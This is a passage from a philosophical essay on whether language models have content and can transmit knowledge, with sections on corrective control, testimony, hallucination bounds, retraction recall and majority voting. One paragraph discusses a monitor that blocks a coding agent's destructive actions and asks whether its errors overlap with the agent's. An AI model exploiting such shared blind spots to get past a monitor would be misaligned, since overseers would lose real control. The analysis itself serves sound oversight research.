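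2. **Detectability.** The arrangement must be able to register a mismatch against some standard. This fails if the monitor records both temperatures but never compares them.
3. **Independence of the check.** The check must not simply repeat the original error. This fails if someone calibrated the monitor using the faulty thermometer.
4. **Attribution.** The signal must be specific enough to guide a response. This fails if the only sign of trouble is a red light that could mean a fault anywhere in the building.
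5. **Effective uptake.** A detected mismatch must be able to lead to an improvement in time. This fails if the alarm is correct and specific, and the staff ignore it every time.

In Reynolds's example the first four conditions hold and only the fifth fails, so a very good detector corrects nothing. All five must also hold along the same path. If one refrigerator has an excellent monitor but the only conscientious technician looks after a different refrigerator, neither has corrective control. Above the minimum, each condition is a matter of degree. Reynolds doesn't combine them into a score, so when one arrangement has a more independent check and another gives more specific alarms, there may be no answer as to which has more control.

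The conditions concern whether an arrangement can correct errors, not how often it does. A nearly perfect thermometer rarely needs correcting, and a bad one may set off a mediocre monitor every day. Reynolds says that if the staff ignore every alarm, the arrangement lacks this ability rather than rarely using it, because the staff are part of the arrangement.

This distinction is hard to apply to people. *Denotation Without Answerability*, by the blogger anotherpanacea, discusses a lawyer whose brief cited a nonexistent case. She was supposed to retrieve and read the opinion, and it seems natural to say that she could have but didn't. But if she never checks citations, Reynolds's treatment of the staff suggests that she and her chatbot lack the capacity. The answer presumably depends on what would get her to check and whether that counts as changing the arrangement. Reynolds requires researchers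 to specify the target and the range of circumstances in advance, which should help, though they still have some freedom in deciding what the people involved can do.

### Two checkers with the same accuracy

Independence is the condition that is easiest to overlook, because a checker can be accurate and still be of little use. Take some invented figures. A model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and two checking programs each decide which answers to flag:

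| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 20 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 | 30 |
| Correct answers flagged | 20 | 70 |
| Correct answers accepted | 880 | 830 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Both checkers judge 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly, but B catches 70 errors and A only 20. A accepts 80% of the model's wrong answers, and B accepts 30%. Reynolds calls this rate conditional error overlap. A high overlap is likely when the checker and the model have learned the same mistakes. If both have learned from text that credits Peano with Gödel's theorem, the checker will accept "Peano" however reliable it is about everything else.

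B may not leave fewer errors than A, because both checkers also flag correct answers. Suppose that the arrangement repairs every error that a checker flags, but also makes every flagged correct answer wrong. Then 80 errors remain and 20 new ones appear with A, while 30 remain and 70 appear with B. Both totals are 100 wrong answers, the same as with no checker.

More generally, let *r* be the share of flagged errors that the arrangement repairs and *s* the share of flagged correct answers that it spoils. The number of wrong answers at the end is

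A: 100 − 20(r − s)

B: 100 − 70(r − s)

If a careful reviewer checks every flagged answer, repairs 80% of the errors and spoils 10% of the correct answers, checker A leaves 86 errors and checker B leaves 51. If the reviewer spoils a larger share than she repairs, both checkers increase the number of errors, B by more. The value of an independent check therefore depends on what happens after it flags an answer, so a study that reports only how many errors a checker caught leaves out information needed to judge that value.

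Knowing where a checker came from isn't enough to tell how much its errors overlap with those of the model it checks. Two models from different companies may share mistakes because they learned from the same text, while a second copy of one model may catch the first copy's errors if it has access to better evidence. Reynolds discusses a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, where a separate program checks the agent's proposed actions and can block destructive ones. Anthropic improved this program by giving it more information about the files it was protecting, but nobody measured whether that made its errors overlap less with the agent's. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* proposes an experiment with checkers matched for accuracy and information, but reports no results from real systems.

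### Bickhard on errors a system can detect

The psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard would object to separating content from error detection. In his *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, representation begins with action. A bacterium swims on while the concentration of sugar is rising and tumbles when it is falling. Swimming on is appropriate only if the conditions ahead are right, so the bacterium's behaviour presupposes that they are. More complex animals keep track of several possible actions and how each would turn out. A child playing with a block expects that turning it back will bring the earlier side into view again. For Bickhard, the content of such expectations is what they presuppose about the world. If the child turns the block back and the side doesn't reappear, something she presupposed was false, and she can notice the error.

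Bickhard argues against theories like Millikan's and Dretske's on the grounds that no animal can consult its own history of selection or learning. To detect its own error, a frog would have to discover what its retinal cells are supposed to indicate and compare this with what is in front of it, but it relies on those same cells to tell what is in front of it. So on these theories, only an outside observer could detect the frog's error. But animals learn from their errors, which requires detecting at least some of them. Bickhard concludes that a theory that can't explain error detection is mistaken about what representation is.

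Bickhard adds that the standard of correctness must belong to the system itself. He discusses a toy car steered by a slot cut into a card, where the right slot takes the car through a maze. The card is "right" only because somebody wants the car to get through. If they wanted it to hit a particular wall, the same card would be wrong, and neither outcome matters to the car. In his view, real standards come from what a living thing has to do to keep itself going.

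A text-only model seems to fail both tests. Pre-training corrects errors about the text, and the training program detects them. In use, the token the model selects becomes the next token, so no prediction about its own output can fail. The standard of accuracy comes from developers and users, much as it does for the toy car. If Bickhard is right, a text-only model's states have no content about Warsaw, and the gap Reynolds describes can't arise for them.

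The argument from learning shows that animals detect some errors, and any theory of content must allow for that. It doesn't show that every state with content must belong to a system that can detect when the state is wrong. An animal can also learn from mistakes without access to its evolutionary history. A frog that strikes at something and gets no food could become less likely to strike at similar things. A follower of Millikan can call this learning from an error without supposing that the frog knows what its cells are for.

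### Davidson's triangle

Donald Davidson's condition involves other creatures. His *Externalisms* addresses the two problems that correlation could not solve: what makes a creature's response to a fake cow a mistake, and why the creature is responding to cows rather than to the light on its own retina. If a second creature reacts to the same cow, the cow is the most plausible cause of both reactions, because the two creatures don't share a retina. If each notices how the other reacts, each can also notice when the other departs from its usual pattern. Two lionesses that watch each other while they corner a gazelle form this kind of triangle with the gazelle.

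Davidson holds that such a triangle is necessary for thought but not sufficient. The creatures also need language and an understanding that they can be wrong. A child who says "That's a table" whenever adults would say it may only have acquired a habit. She has mastered the word when she understands that the sentence could be false even when she says it. One sign of this is that she changes her mind because of something she has observed, not merely because other people disagree.

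Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, examines an argument from Davidson's earlier work that only communication with others can give anyone the idea of error, and doubts that a second thinker is necessary. For example, someone might think she sees a man on a hillside, then walk closer and find a small withered tree there. Men do not turn into trees, so she has to give up one of her beliefs, and she can regard the earlier one as a mistake without consulting anybody. Ludwig also asks why a thinker must actually have communicated with others, since having a concept seems to depend on what she could do in the right circumstances. On this view, it is easier for someone with little present contact with the world to have thoughts, and a prisoner in a dark cell would presumably keep the idea of error.

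A text-only model has a lot of evidence about how people react to cows, but no reactions of its own to compare with theirs. It also can't take a closer look at an animal to check whether it is a cow. When a chatbot withdraws a claim after a user objects, it has adjusted to the user. By Davidson's standard, this doesn't yet show that it grasps the difference between agreeing with people and being right.

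In one respect, though, Davidson's requirement is weaker than Reynolds's corrective control, because one can understand that a belief might be false without having any way to find out whether it is.

### Haugeland and being committed to a standard

In his book *Having Thought*, John Haugeland wanted to explain how everyone could be wrong about something at once. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains that he thought this was impossible for some things, such as greetings, because whatever everybody treats as a proper greeting is one, though everyone could be wrong about deer. A hiker might take a distant animal for a deer, then walk up to it and take it for a cow. Haugeland holds that these two findings conflict only given a standard that deer do not turn into cows.

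The hiker must also be committed to that standard. If she dropped it at the first sign of trouble, she would never find that she had made a mistake. When findings clash, she must try to find out what went wrong and fix it, and if she keeps failing, she must be prepared to give up that whole way of understanding things. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview by Pagondiotis, Haugeland describes this as a kind of responsibility, which includes abandoning a theory that does not fit what we observe.

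Haugeland's conditions are quite close to Reynolds's list. The second look at the animal is a partly independent check, and fixing what went wrong is a form of uptake. But Haugeland treats these as conditions for thinking about objects at all, while Reynolds treats them as conditions for correcting what one thinks.

*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland protects the standards from being wrong. If it turned out that all cats had always been robots, he would have to say there had never been any cats, since being an animal was part of the standard for being a cat. It seems more natural to say that there were cats and we were mistaken about them. This objection extends what people can correct, so it doesn't support the view that something can have content without being able to correct errors.

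Toribio suggests a way to accommodate both sides by distinguishing "mindless misrepresentation", in which a system that is working properly gets something wrong but cannot be held responsible for it, from "cognitive error", for which it can. The frog's response to a pellet looks like mindless misrepresentation, and the hiker's judgement like cognitive error. On this view, a language model could misrepresent Poland's capital without being able to make a cognitive error about it, and Haugeland would have described only the more demanding kind of mistake. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025), which discusses language models, argues that to understand language, a system must care about the world and be able to take responsibility, which Haugeland called "giving a damn". Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, since they claim only that some of a model's states have content.

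### Referring to what one cannot check

The most direct reply to all three philosophers is that people refer to many things they can't check. As anotherpanacea points out, a blind person can talk about a cat, and a historian can refer to a dead monarch she knows only from records. Koch's Martha can ask whether Obama is alive even if nobody within reach can tell her.

These examples show that people can refer to a thing without being able to detect their errors about it. Bickhard, Davidson and Haugeland need not deny this. The blind person can pick up the cat, and the historian has probably spent years finding mistakes in other records. Both have been wrong about many things and found out. The examples are therefore compatible with a weaker requirement, that a system must be able to detect some errors about the world before it can think about anything it can't check. This resembles Harnad's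 requirement of direct grounding, and the two sides disagree about cases like a text-only model. Examples involving people can't settle the disagreement, because people always have some experience of finding out that they were wrong about the world.

Reynolds's conclusion holds for particular topics even if this weaker requirement is correct. The historian's beliefs about the monarch have content even though there may be no way left to discover that one of them is false. The same would be true of a robot that could check where the cups were but had only read about Poland. But the requirement does cast doubt on the claim that a text-only model's internal states could have content even if the model had no corrective control over anything.

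Bickhard, Davidson and Haugeland set conditions on creatures that represent or think. Those conditions don't rule out false printed sentences, since nobody requires a page to detect its own mistakes before it can contain one. If Koch is right that a model's words inherit their reference from the training text, then a model's sentence "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" would be false the day after Poland moved its capital, whether or not anything inside the model was ever about Warsaw.

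## What training preserves of human testimony

Most people who know that Warsaw is the capital of Poland heard it from a teacher or read it somewhere, and have never checked. Philosophers call this way of learning testimony, and they usually count books and road signs as well as speech. If people can know so much by taking someone else's word for it, perhaps a model trained on people's words can pass their knowledge on.

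### What testimony involves

Suppose a librarian tells a student that the library closes at six. She presents this as true and takes responsibility for it, so he can complain if he finds the doors locked at five. He trusts her, but he would have a reason to stop believing her if he noticed that she was reading last year's timetable. Philosophers call such a reason a defeater.

Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. David Hume thought we should believe reports only because experience has shown how well reports of that kind match the facts. Thomas Reid replied that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, so trust is reasonable unless something counts against it. C. A. J. Coady, who sides with Reid, points out that nobody has personally checked more than a tiny fraction of the reports they rely on. Jennifer Lackey thinks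 each side is half right, because the speaker's words must be reliable and the hearer must have some positive reason to accept them.

Lackey also argues that speakers can pass on knowledge they don't have. A teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds may still teach it accurately, and her pupils can learn from her that humans evolved. This matters for language models because it suggests that the source of a statement need not believe it. But the teacher's lessons are reliable because she follows a textbook that other people have checked.

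### Whether a model is a hearer or a speaker

During pre-training, a model is at best an unusual hearer, because training weights conflicting reports largely by how often people repeated them, regardless of who wrote them. Developers exclude some sources beforehand, but that reflects their judgement about whom to trust rather than the model's.

In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) identifies three assumptions that stop philosophers from counting a model as a speaker. A speaker must intend to testify, must be open to criticism as a rational and responsible agent, and must be someone others can trust, not merely rely on. He accepts that models meet none of these conditions, but notes that the first is doubtful even for people, since readers learn about Sylvia Plath's life from diaries she did not write for publication.

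Freiman proposes a separate category of "AI-testimony". A person gains knowledge from AI-testimony if an AI system generates a statement without direct human involvement, the person experiences it much as they would a human's statement, and the statement is true. A recorded railway announcement doesn't qualify, because a person composed it. This definition is too generous. If a model correctly guesses a stranger's birthday, a user who believes the guess meets every condition but doesn't know when the stranger was born. The definition omits the reliability that Lackey requires. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 master's thesis, contrasts revising the concept of testimony, as Freiman does, with modelling AI systems as if they were testifiers.

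Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine cannot assert anything, mainly because nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it. In their view, a machine's output is therefore no reason for belief unless a person vouches for it. They compare a model to Brandom's parrot, which reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, but the parrot has made no claim.

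That concession weakens their conclusion, because a listener who knows that the parrot is reliable already has a reason to believe that something is red. Sparrow and Flenady would reply that the listener is then the one vouching for the parrot, and they accept that a good record over time can justify this. But a language model's record covers only the topics someone has tested. A manufacturer can vouch for a thermometer because it does one thing, while vouching for everything a chatbot prints about chemistry, case law and medieval Poland seems much harder.

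Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that a speaker can make assertions only if others can sanction it and its output has the function of describing something. They argue that pre-training alone does not give a model's output this function. Fine-tuning for correctness may do so, which is close to where Coelho Mollo and Millière locate the clearest source of content, but others still can't sanction the model. People can, however, use a model to make their own assertions, as when a press officer publishes text that a chatbot drafted.

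In an abstract for a 2026 conference at UC Irvine, Ted Mark suggests that a model can also produce indirect reports of what some speaker would say. On his account, the model's output can justify a belief if, among other things, the speaker is an authority on the topic, the speaker has asserted the claim somewhere, and the model reliably reports the assertion. This would make a model rather like a press digest, except that a digest names its sources. A chatbot's answer may blend the work of thousands of writers, and often it doesn't report any particular authority's assertion.

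Reynolds concludes that a model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing", and so is neither a normal hearer nor a speaker who takes responsibility. That seems right, but people may still be able to learn from the output, as they do from old diaries and thermometers. Whether they can depends more on how well the output reflects the facts than on the model's testimonial standing.

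### Why knowledge is harder to pass on than reference

Luke picked up a name that refers to Peano from a single false sentence, but he learned almost nothing about Peano from it. Knowledge is lost much more easily than reference when people pass on what they have heard. Suppose ten people pass on the date of Peano's birth by word of mouth, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of garbling it. The name will very likely still refer to Peano at the end, but the chance that nobody has garbled the date is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

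People limit this damage by asking again, comparing accounts and looking things up. Whether a model's output can pass on knowledge therefore depends partly on how these checks affected its training text and whether training preserved the results.

### Corrections that survive training

Inherited constraint is the effect of past corrections on a model's present output. Spelled out for a particular topic, Reynolds's condition for it has three parts:

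1. People compared claims about the topic with the facts and changed the claims that didn't match.
2. The changed claims, or clear signs of the change, reached the text that developers selected for training.
3. Training made the model's output follow the changed claims and not the old ones.

If healthy people were two degrees warmer than they are, thermometers would have shown it, and medical books would give a higher figure for normal body temperature. A model trained on those books would give the higher figure too.

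Suppose that a government's newspapers report the grain harvest every year, and that editors change any figure that falls short of the official plan. These newspapers may be as voluminous and consistent as the medical literature, and their editors just as strict, so a model could learn to reproduce both equally well. But if the harvest had been half the size, the newspapers would have printed the same figure, and the model would have reproduced it. If the government had announced a different plan, the figure would have changed. The editors' corrections therefore constrain the model's output to match the plan rather than the harvest. The the phrase "the harvest of 1951" still refers to that year's harvest, which is why the figure is false.

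Real training text mixes the two kinds of writing. A model may also have learned from historians who exposed the false figures, and the outcome then depends on how much of each kind it saw and on what fine-tuning rewarded. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models reproduce errors from their training text, though fine-tuning reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

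The same test applies to what chatbots print about themselves. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses a distinction between informants, whose word we take, and mere sources of information, such as thermometers. It objects that people treat chatbots as informants about facts but dismiss their reports about their own inner states. There may be a good reason for the difference. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the standard denial of consciousness to the small set of example dialogues used for fine-tuning, where it was common, though it was almost absent from the pre-training text. Šekrst argues that a report about an inner state is evidence only if it refers to that state and the state helped to cause it. People who wrote about body temperature had measured it, but nobody who wrote the pre-training text could have examined the inner states of a model that did not yet exist.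 The denial therefore doesn't seem to have inherited any correction against those states, whatever they are.

### Patterns and particulars

Reynolds predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a body of writing better than its particulars. Thousands of passages give the boiling point of water at sea level as 100°C, and all of them push a model's parameters in the same direction. Perhaps only two or three passages give the volume number of a particular article, and a different number would fit the citation format just as well. Some exact strings survive, especially famous ones, but quotations, identifiers, dates and lists of authors should be much easier to lose than the style of the documents that contain them.

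People use these details to check a claim. If a student discovers that a historian made up his sources, she can go through her notes and cross out whatever came from him. Pre-training combines what the model learns from the historian with everything else and keeps no general record of which passage supported which answer. People forget their sources too, but they can often go back to the book.

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles. All three sound like dissertations in his field, but all three were wrong, and so were the years the chatbots gave. This fits Reynolds's prediction that training preserves the genre but not the identifying details. Three answers from models that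 are now more than a year old cannot show how common such errors are.

### Facts that appear only once

Mathematics gives us reason to expect errors about particulars even when the training text contains no mistakes. Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave an early version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and Kalai and colleagues later extended it to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

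Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from anything else. It assumes that:

- each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others;
- everything in the training text is true, and there is only one way to write each fact;
- the questions used to test the model come up with the same frequencies as in the training text.

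Let N be the number of training examples, and let *sr*, the singleton rate, be the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by N. Let *E* be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is roughly the difference between how often the model gives its high-probability answers and how often those answers occur in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training tends to keep δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

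For example, take 100 million statements of people's birthdays, 20 million of which are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 0.2, and each question has 364 wrong answers. If δ is zero, the error rate is at least

0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18

so the model will get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 the formula guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, which in the first example means about 20%. So the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

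The errors come from birthdays that never appeared in the training text. A model could memorise all 20 million birthdays that appeared once. These singletons matter because the share of examples seen only once is a good estimate of how often the next example will be entirely new. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. When a name is new, the model has no information about the date. It could print "I don't know", but people who write about birthdays rarely do, so a model that matches their writing will usually print a date.

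The bound therefore applies to models that imitate their training text, and it doesn't show that every language model must make such errors. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise prints "I don't know" would never make one. Fine-tuning could teach a model to admit ignorance more often, but they argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right improves the expected score. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and penalising wrong answers accordingly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 90% chance of being right.

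How much the bound matters in practice depends on how arbitrary the facts are. A person's date of birth has almost no connection with anything else about them, but the subject of their dissertation is related to their later work. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 version, in its first form, becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, unless one makes a further assumption about probabilities. In the newer version, the correction for sample size shrinks as the text grows.

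The bound also fits the common observation that models do better on famous facts. Kalai and colleagues say that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, while DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, even though the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. These examples are again illustrations and don't measure how error rates vary with how often a fact appears.

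### Whether models register retractions

When a journal retracts an article, it withdraws its support for the findings. A retraction is therefore a public defeater and a good test of whether training preserves corrections. The original article usually remains in circulation, along with news stories and summaries that present its findings as sound, so a model's training data may contain the claim many more times than the retraction.

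Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models that ran without access to the web. He chose 161 articles that had attracted a lot of attention online and that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He gave each model the title and abstract and asked whether the article had been retracted:

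| Model | Retracted articles recognised, out of 161 |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

The models had retained some information about retractions. When Thelwall asked the same question about articles in eight other journals, they wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of about 49,000 usable answers. All three also recognised the same 14 retracted articles, when chance would have produced about one such article at most. But the models missed more than 80% of the retracted articles, even though these were prominent cases whose retractions they should have had the best chance of learning about.

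Even when a model correctly reported a retraction, it usually got the details wrong, often naming the wrong journal and almost always giving the wrong volume number. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of one paper on superconductivity to poor reproducibility and fabricated data. According to the official notice, the paper did not accurately report where the materials came from, what measurements were made or how the data were processed. The model had kept the general idea that something was wrong with the data and filled in a typical reason.

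In one false alarm, a model wrote a full retraction notice for an article that had never been retracted. The notice included a journal, overlapping publications, an appeal to publishing-ethics guidelines and an editor's sign-off, but everything in it except the article's title was false.

A model can't make up for this by judging the articles itself. Thelwall also asked the models whether articles contained clear errors in their methods, and Gemma 3 reported such errors in at least 97% of the articles from every journal. A model can learn that a journal has withdrawn an article only from a record of the withdrawal. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of what happens without such a record, in which the small model OLMo 3 7B confidently repeats findings without accounting for later corrections.

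Thelwall's prompt may have made the models look worse than they are. It told them to answer from the title and abstract, and they often replied that these did not mention a retraction. He suggests that models may store the information in a way that titles and abstracts don't often retrieve, so a different question might have recovered more of it. That would not help much when a student asks for a summary of an article's findings and has no reason to mention retractions. An earlier study by Thelwall and others suggested that models might never take a retraction into account when asked about an article's findings.

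## When agreement is evidence of truth

A student who worries that a chatbot has given her a retracted finding might ask it again, or ask a different chatbot. If the answers agree, she will probably feel more confident. Whether she should depends on why they agree. Philosophers have studied this question mostly by thinking about witnesses in court.

### Coherent beliefs and true ones

If someone gives a reason for a belief, we can ask for a reason for that reason, and so on without end. Some philosophers stop this regress with beliefs that need no further support, such as reports of present experience. In 1985, Laurence BonJour argued instead for a coherence theory of justification, in which a whole system of beliefs is justified if it is coherent enough, and single beliefs are justified as parts of it. A coherent system contains no contradictions and few unexplained anomalies, and its beliefs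 support each other rather than each depending on the one before it.

The obvious objection is that a system could be coherent and have no contact with the facts. In *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell imagined a novelist who invents a past for the world that fits everything we know but never happened. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, adds that a good novel may be far more coherent than reality.

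BonJour answered by giving a special role to "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which come to us without inference, as perceptual beliefs do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, most influential coherence theorists make some exception of this kind for beliefs close to experience. A text-only model has no perceptual beliefs. The closest it has are other people's reports, so whether coherence is evidence of truth for the model depends on what agreement among those reports can show.

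Russell himself was arguing against a different theory, the coherence theory of truth, which says that to be true is to belong to a coherent system. A coherence theorist about justification can accept that "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" is true because of a fact about Poland. Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that the coherence theory of justification leads to the coherence theory of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, he reasoned that if truth were a match with the facts, nothing would guarantee that coherent beliefs were true, so coherence could not be a test of truth. But a test doesn't have to guarantee the right result, and a thermometer is a test for fever even though it sometimes misses one. Russell thought that coherence is often an important test of truth once we already know some truths.

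### Three witnesses

Suppose that someone has robbed a bank and there are ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Roche (2010), in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, starts from a case like this, in which the probability that Smith is guilty is 0.1. Three witnesses now say that he did it. Each would say so with probability 0.8 if he is guilty and 0.2 if he is innocent. If the witnesses are independent, Bayes's theorem gives

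P(guilty | three reports) = (0.1 × 0.8³) / (0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.2³) ≈ 0.88

A single report would have raised the probability only to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31.

Independence means that once we know whether Smith is guilty, hearing one witness doesn't help us predict what the others will say. If the second and third witnesses are only repeating the first, we in effect have one report, and the probability that he is guilty is 0.31. As Bovens and Hartmann (2006) point out in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, we can't distinguish sources that act in unison from a single source. If the witnesses dislike Smith and would accuse him with the same probability whether or not he did it, the probability that he is guilty stays at 0.1, however many witnesses there are.

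The American philosopher C. I. Lewis made the case for independent reports in 1946. He claimed that even fairly unreliable witnesses can make a story very probable by agreeing on it, because there are so many false stories that each of them could have told. Suppose each witness names the culprit only 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine suspects at random. A witness is then 0.2 / (0.8/9) = 2.25 times as likely to name Smith if he is guilty as if he isn't. When *n* such witnesses independently name him, the odds that he is guilty are

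(1/9) × 2.25ⁿ

Agreement among witnesses can be evidence of truth even when each witness is wrong four times out of five. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and each witness independently gives the right answer one time in five and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong answers at random. If three witnesses all give the same answer, the probability that it is right is about 56%, and with five witnesses it is about 87%.

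Lewis added that the reports must have some credibility of their own. BonJour thought instead that agreement among independent witnesses could be convincing even if no report had any credibility by itself. Olsson proved that Lewis was right on the standard definitions. If a report alone leaves the probability of Smith's guilt unchanged, it is exactly as likely when he is innocent as when he is guilty. Combining independent reports of this kind therefore leaves the probability unchanged too, as with the witnesses who dislike Smith.

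Defenders of BonJour have questioned the definitions. Roche reads him as requiring only that each report leave the claim with a probability of 0.5, but a report that raises Smith's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 is already strong evidence. Michael Huemer published an early version of the proof in 1997 and later decided that it used the wrong definitions of independence and credibility. Under his new definitions, BonJour's position is at least consistent, though this doesn't show that agreement ever creates credibility out of nothing.

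### Why more coherence need not mean more truth

Bovens and Hartmann proved that more coherent reports are not always more likely to all be true, however one measures coherence, even if the witnesses are independent and somewhat credible. One measure, which Olsson discusses, divides the probability that two claims are both true by the probability that at least one is. Another, by Tomoji Shogenji, also gives more credit for agreeing on something specific. The proof avoids choosing between such measures by assuming only that coherence depends on the probabilities of the claims.

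Let *r* be the reliability of a source, defined as

r = 1 − P(report | claim false) / P(report | claim true)

For the witnesses in the first calculation, *r* is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Let *aᵢ* be the probability, before any reports, that exactly *i* of the claims are false. After independent sources have reported all the claims, the probability that every one of them is true is

a₀ / Σ aᵢ(1 − r)ⁱ

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three claims:

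| | a₀ (all true) | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ (all false) | All true after reports, r = 0.5 | All true after reports, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set S | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Set T | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Very reliable sources seldom report two falsehoods together, so the main danger is that just one claim is false, which is more likely in S. Less reliable sources often report two false claims, and both claims are much more likely to be false in T. A measure that ranks S as more coherent is therefore wrong when the sources are very reliable, and one that ranks T higher is wrong when they are less reliable.

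Olsson proved a similar theorem for two witnesses of uncertain reliability who say exactly the same thing. These results show that we can't use the degree of coherence on its own to decide which of two stories is more likely to be true. Agreement can still be evidence of truth, and the figure of 0.88 for the three witnesses stands. In practice, coherence may be a better guide than the theorems suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on justification cites computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which more coherence usually went with higher probability, on almost all the established measures. Hartmann and Trpin propose a new measure that tracks truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is probably our best guide when we lack more direct evidence.

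Suppose Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued from examples like this that coherence doesn't lead to truth, because three claims are less likely to be true together than the first two alone. Bovens and Olsson replied that Rick's report is also evidence, and that the larger, more coherent set can be more probable once we count it. But if a language model generates the first two claims and then, without a report like Rick's, adds that Tweety is a penguin to reconcile them, the text becomes more coherent but we learn nothing about Tweety.

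### Copies in the training text

Pre-training gives copies of a report much the same weight as independent reports. If a news agency gets a name wrong and a thousand websites reprint the story, the model is trained on the mistake a thousand times. Developers can remove exact duplicates beforehand, but reworded versions of the same story are harder to recognise. A reader who took a thousand such versions for independent reports would become nearly certain of a claim that deserves only as much confidence as a single report. A model may therefore give an answer high probability because many people found it out independently, or because many people copied it from a source that had not established it.

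### Asking the same model again

In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency. A model reasons through a question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the most common final answer is used as the output. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) credits the method with significant improvements on several reasoning tasks. Developers have since used agreement between samples for other purposes, such as estimating confidence, deciding which questions need a more expensive model, and deciding when not to answer.

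A simple calculation shows why voting can help. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability *p*. The probability that a majority of 11 samples is right is

Σ C(11, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of 11. For p = 0.6 this is about 75%, and with 101 samples it rises to about 98%. For p = 0.4, though, it is about 25%, and with 101 samples it falls to about 2%. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers.

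The samples in this calculation are independent because the software draws each one separately, but they share the same *p*, which depends on the question and the model's parameters. If *p* is 0.6 on half the questions in a test and 0.4 on the other half, a single sample and a majority vote of any size are both right half the time. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result that, as the number of voters grows, the share of wrong majorities approaches the probability that whatever the voters have in common pushes each one's chance of being right below one half. So if a model prefers the wrong one of two answers on 30% of questions, extra samples will bring its error rate toward 30% but no lower.

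When there are many possible answers, the right one can be the most common without being the majority. If a model gets a number right 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over seventy other numbers, each wrong number comes up only 1% of the time, so the right one will almost certainly be the most common in a large sample. Lewis's witnesses were convincing for the same reason, since people who make mistakes independently are unlikely to give the same wrong account.

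Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how far one can trust such agreement. Fifty-three students on a graduate course put overlapping sets of questions to models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family and drew 50 samples for each, 265,000 in all. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The table gives the average share of samples that agreed with the most common answer, how often that answer was right, and the rank correlation between the two:

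| | Average agreement | Most common answer right | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, science | 82% | 52% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1, science | 89% | 48% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, mathematics | 46% | 24% | 0.52 |
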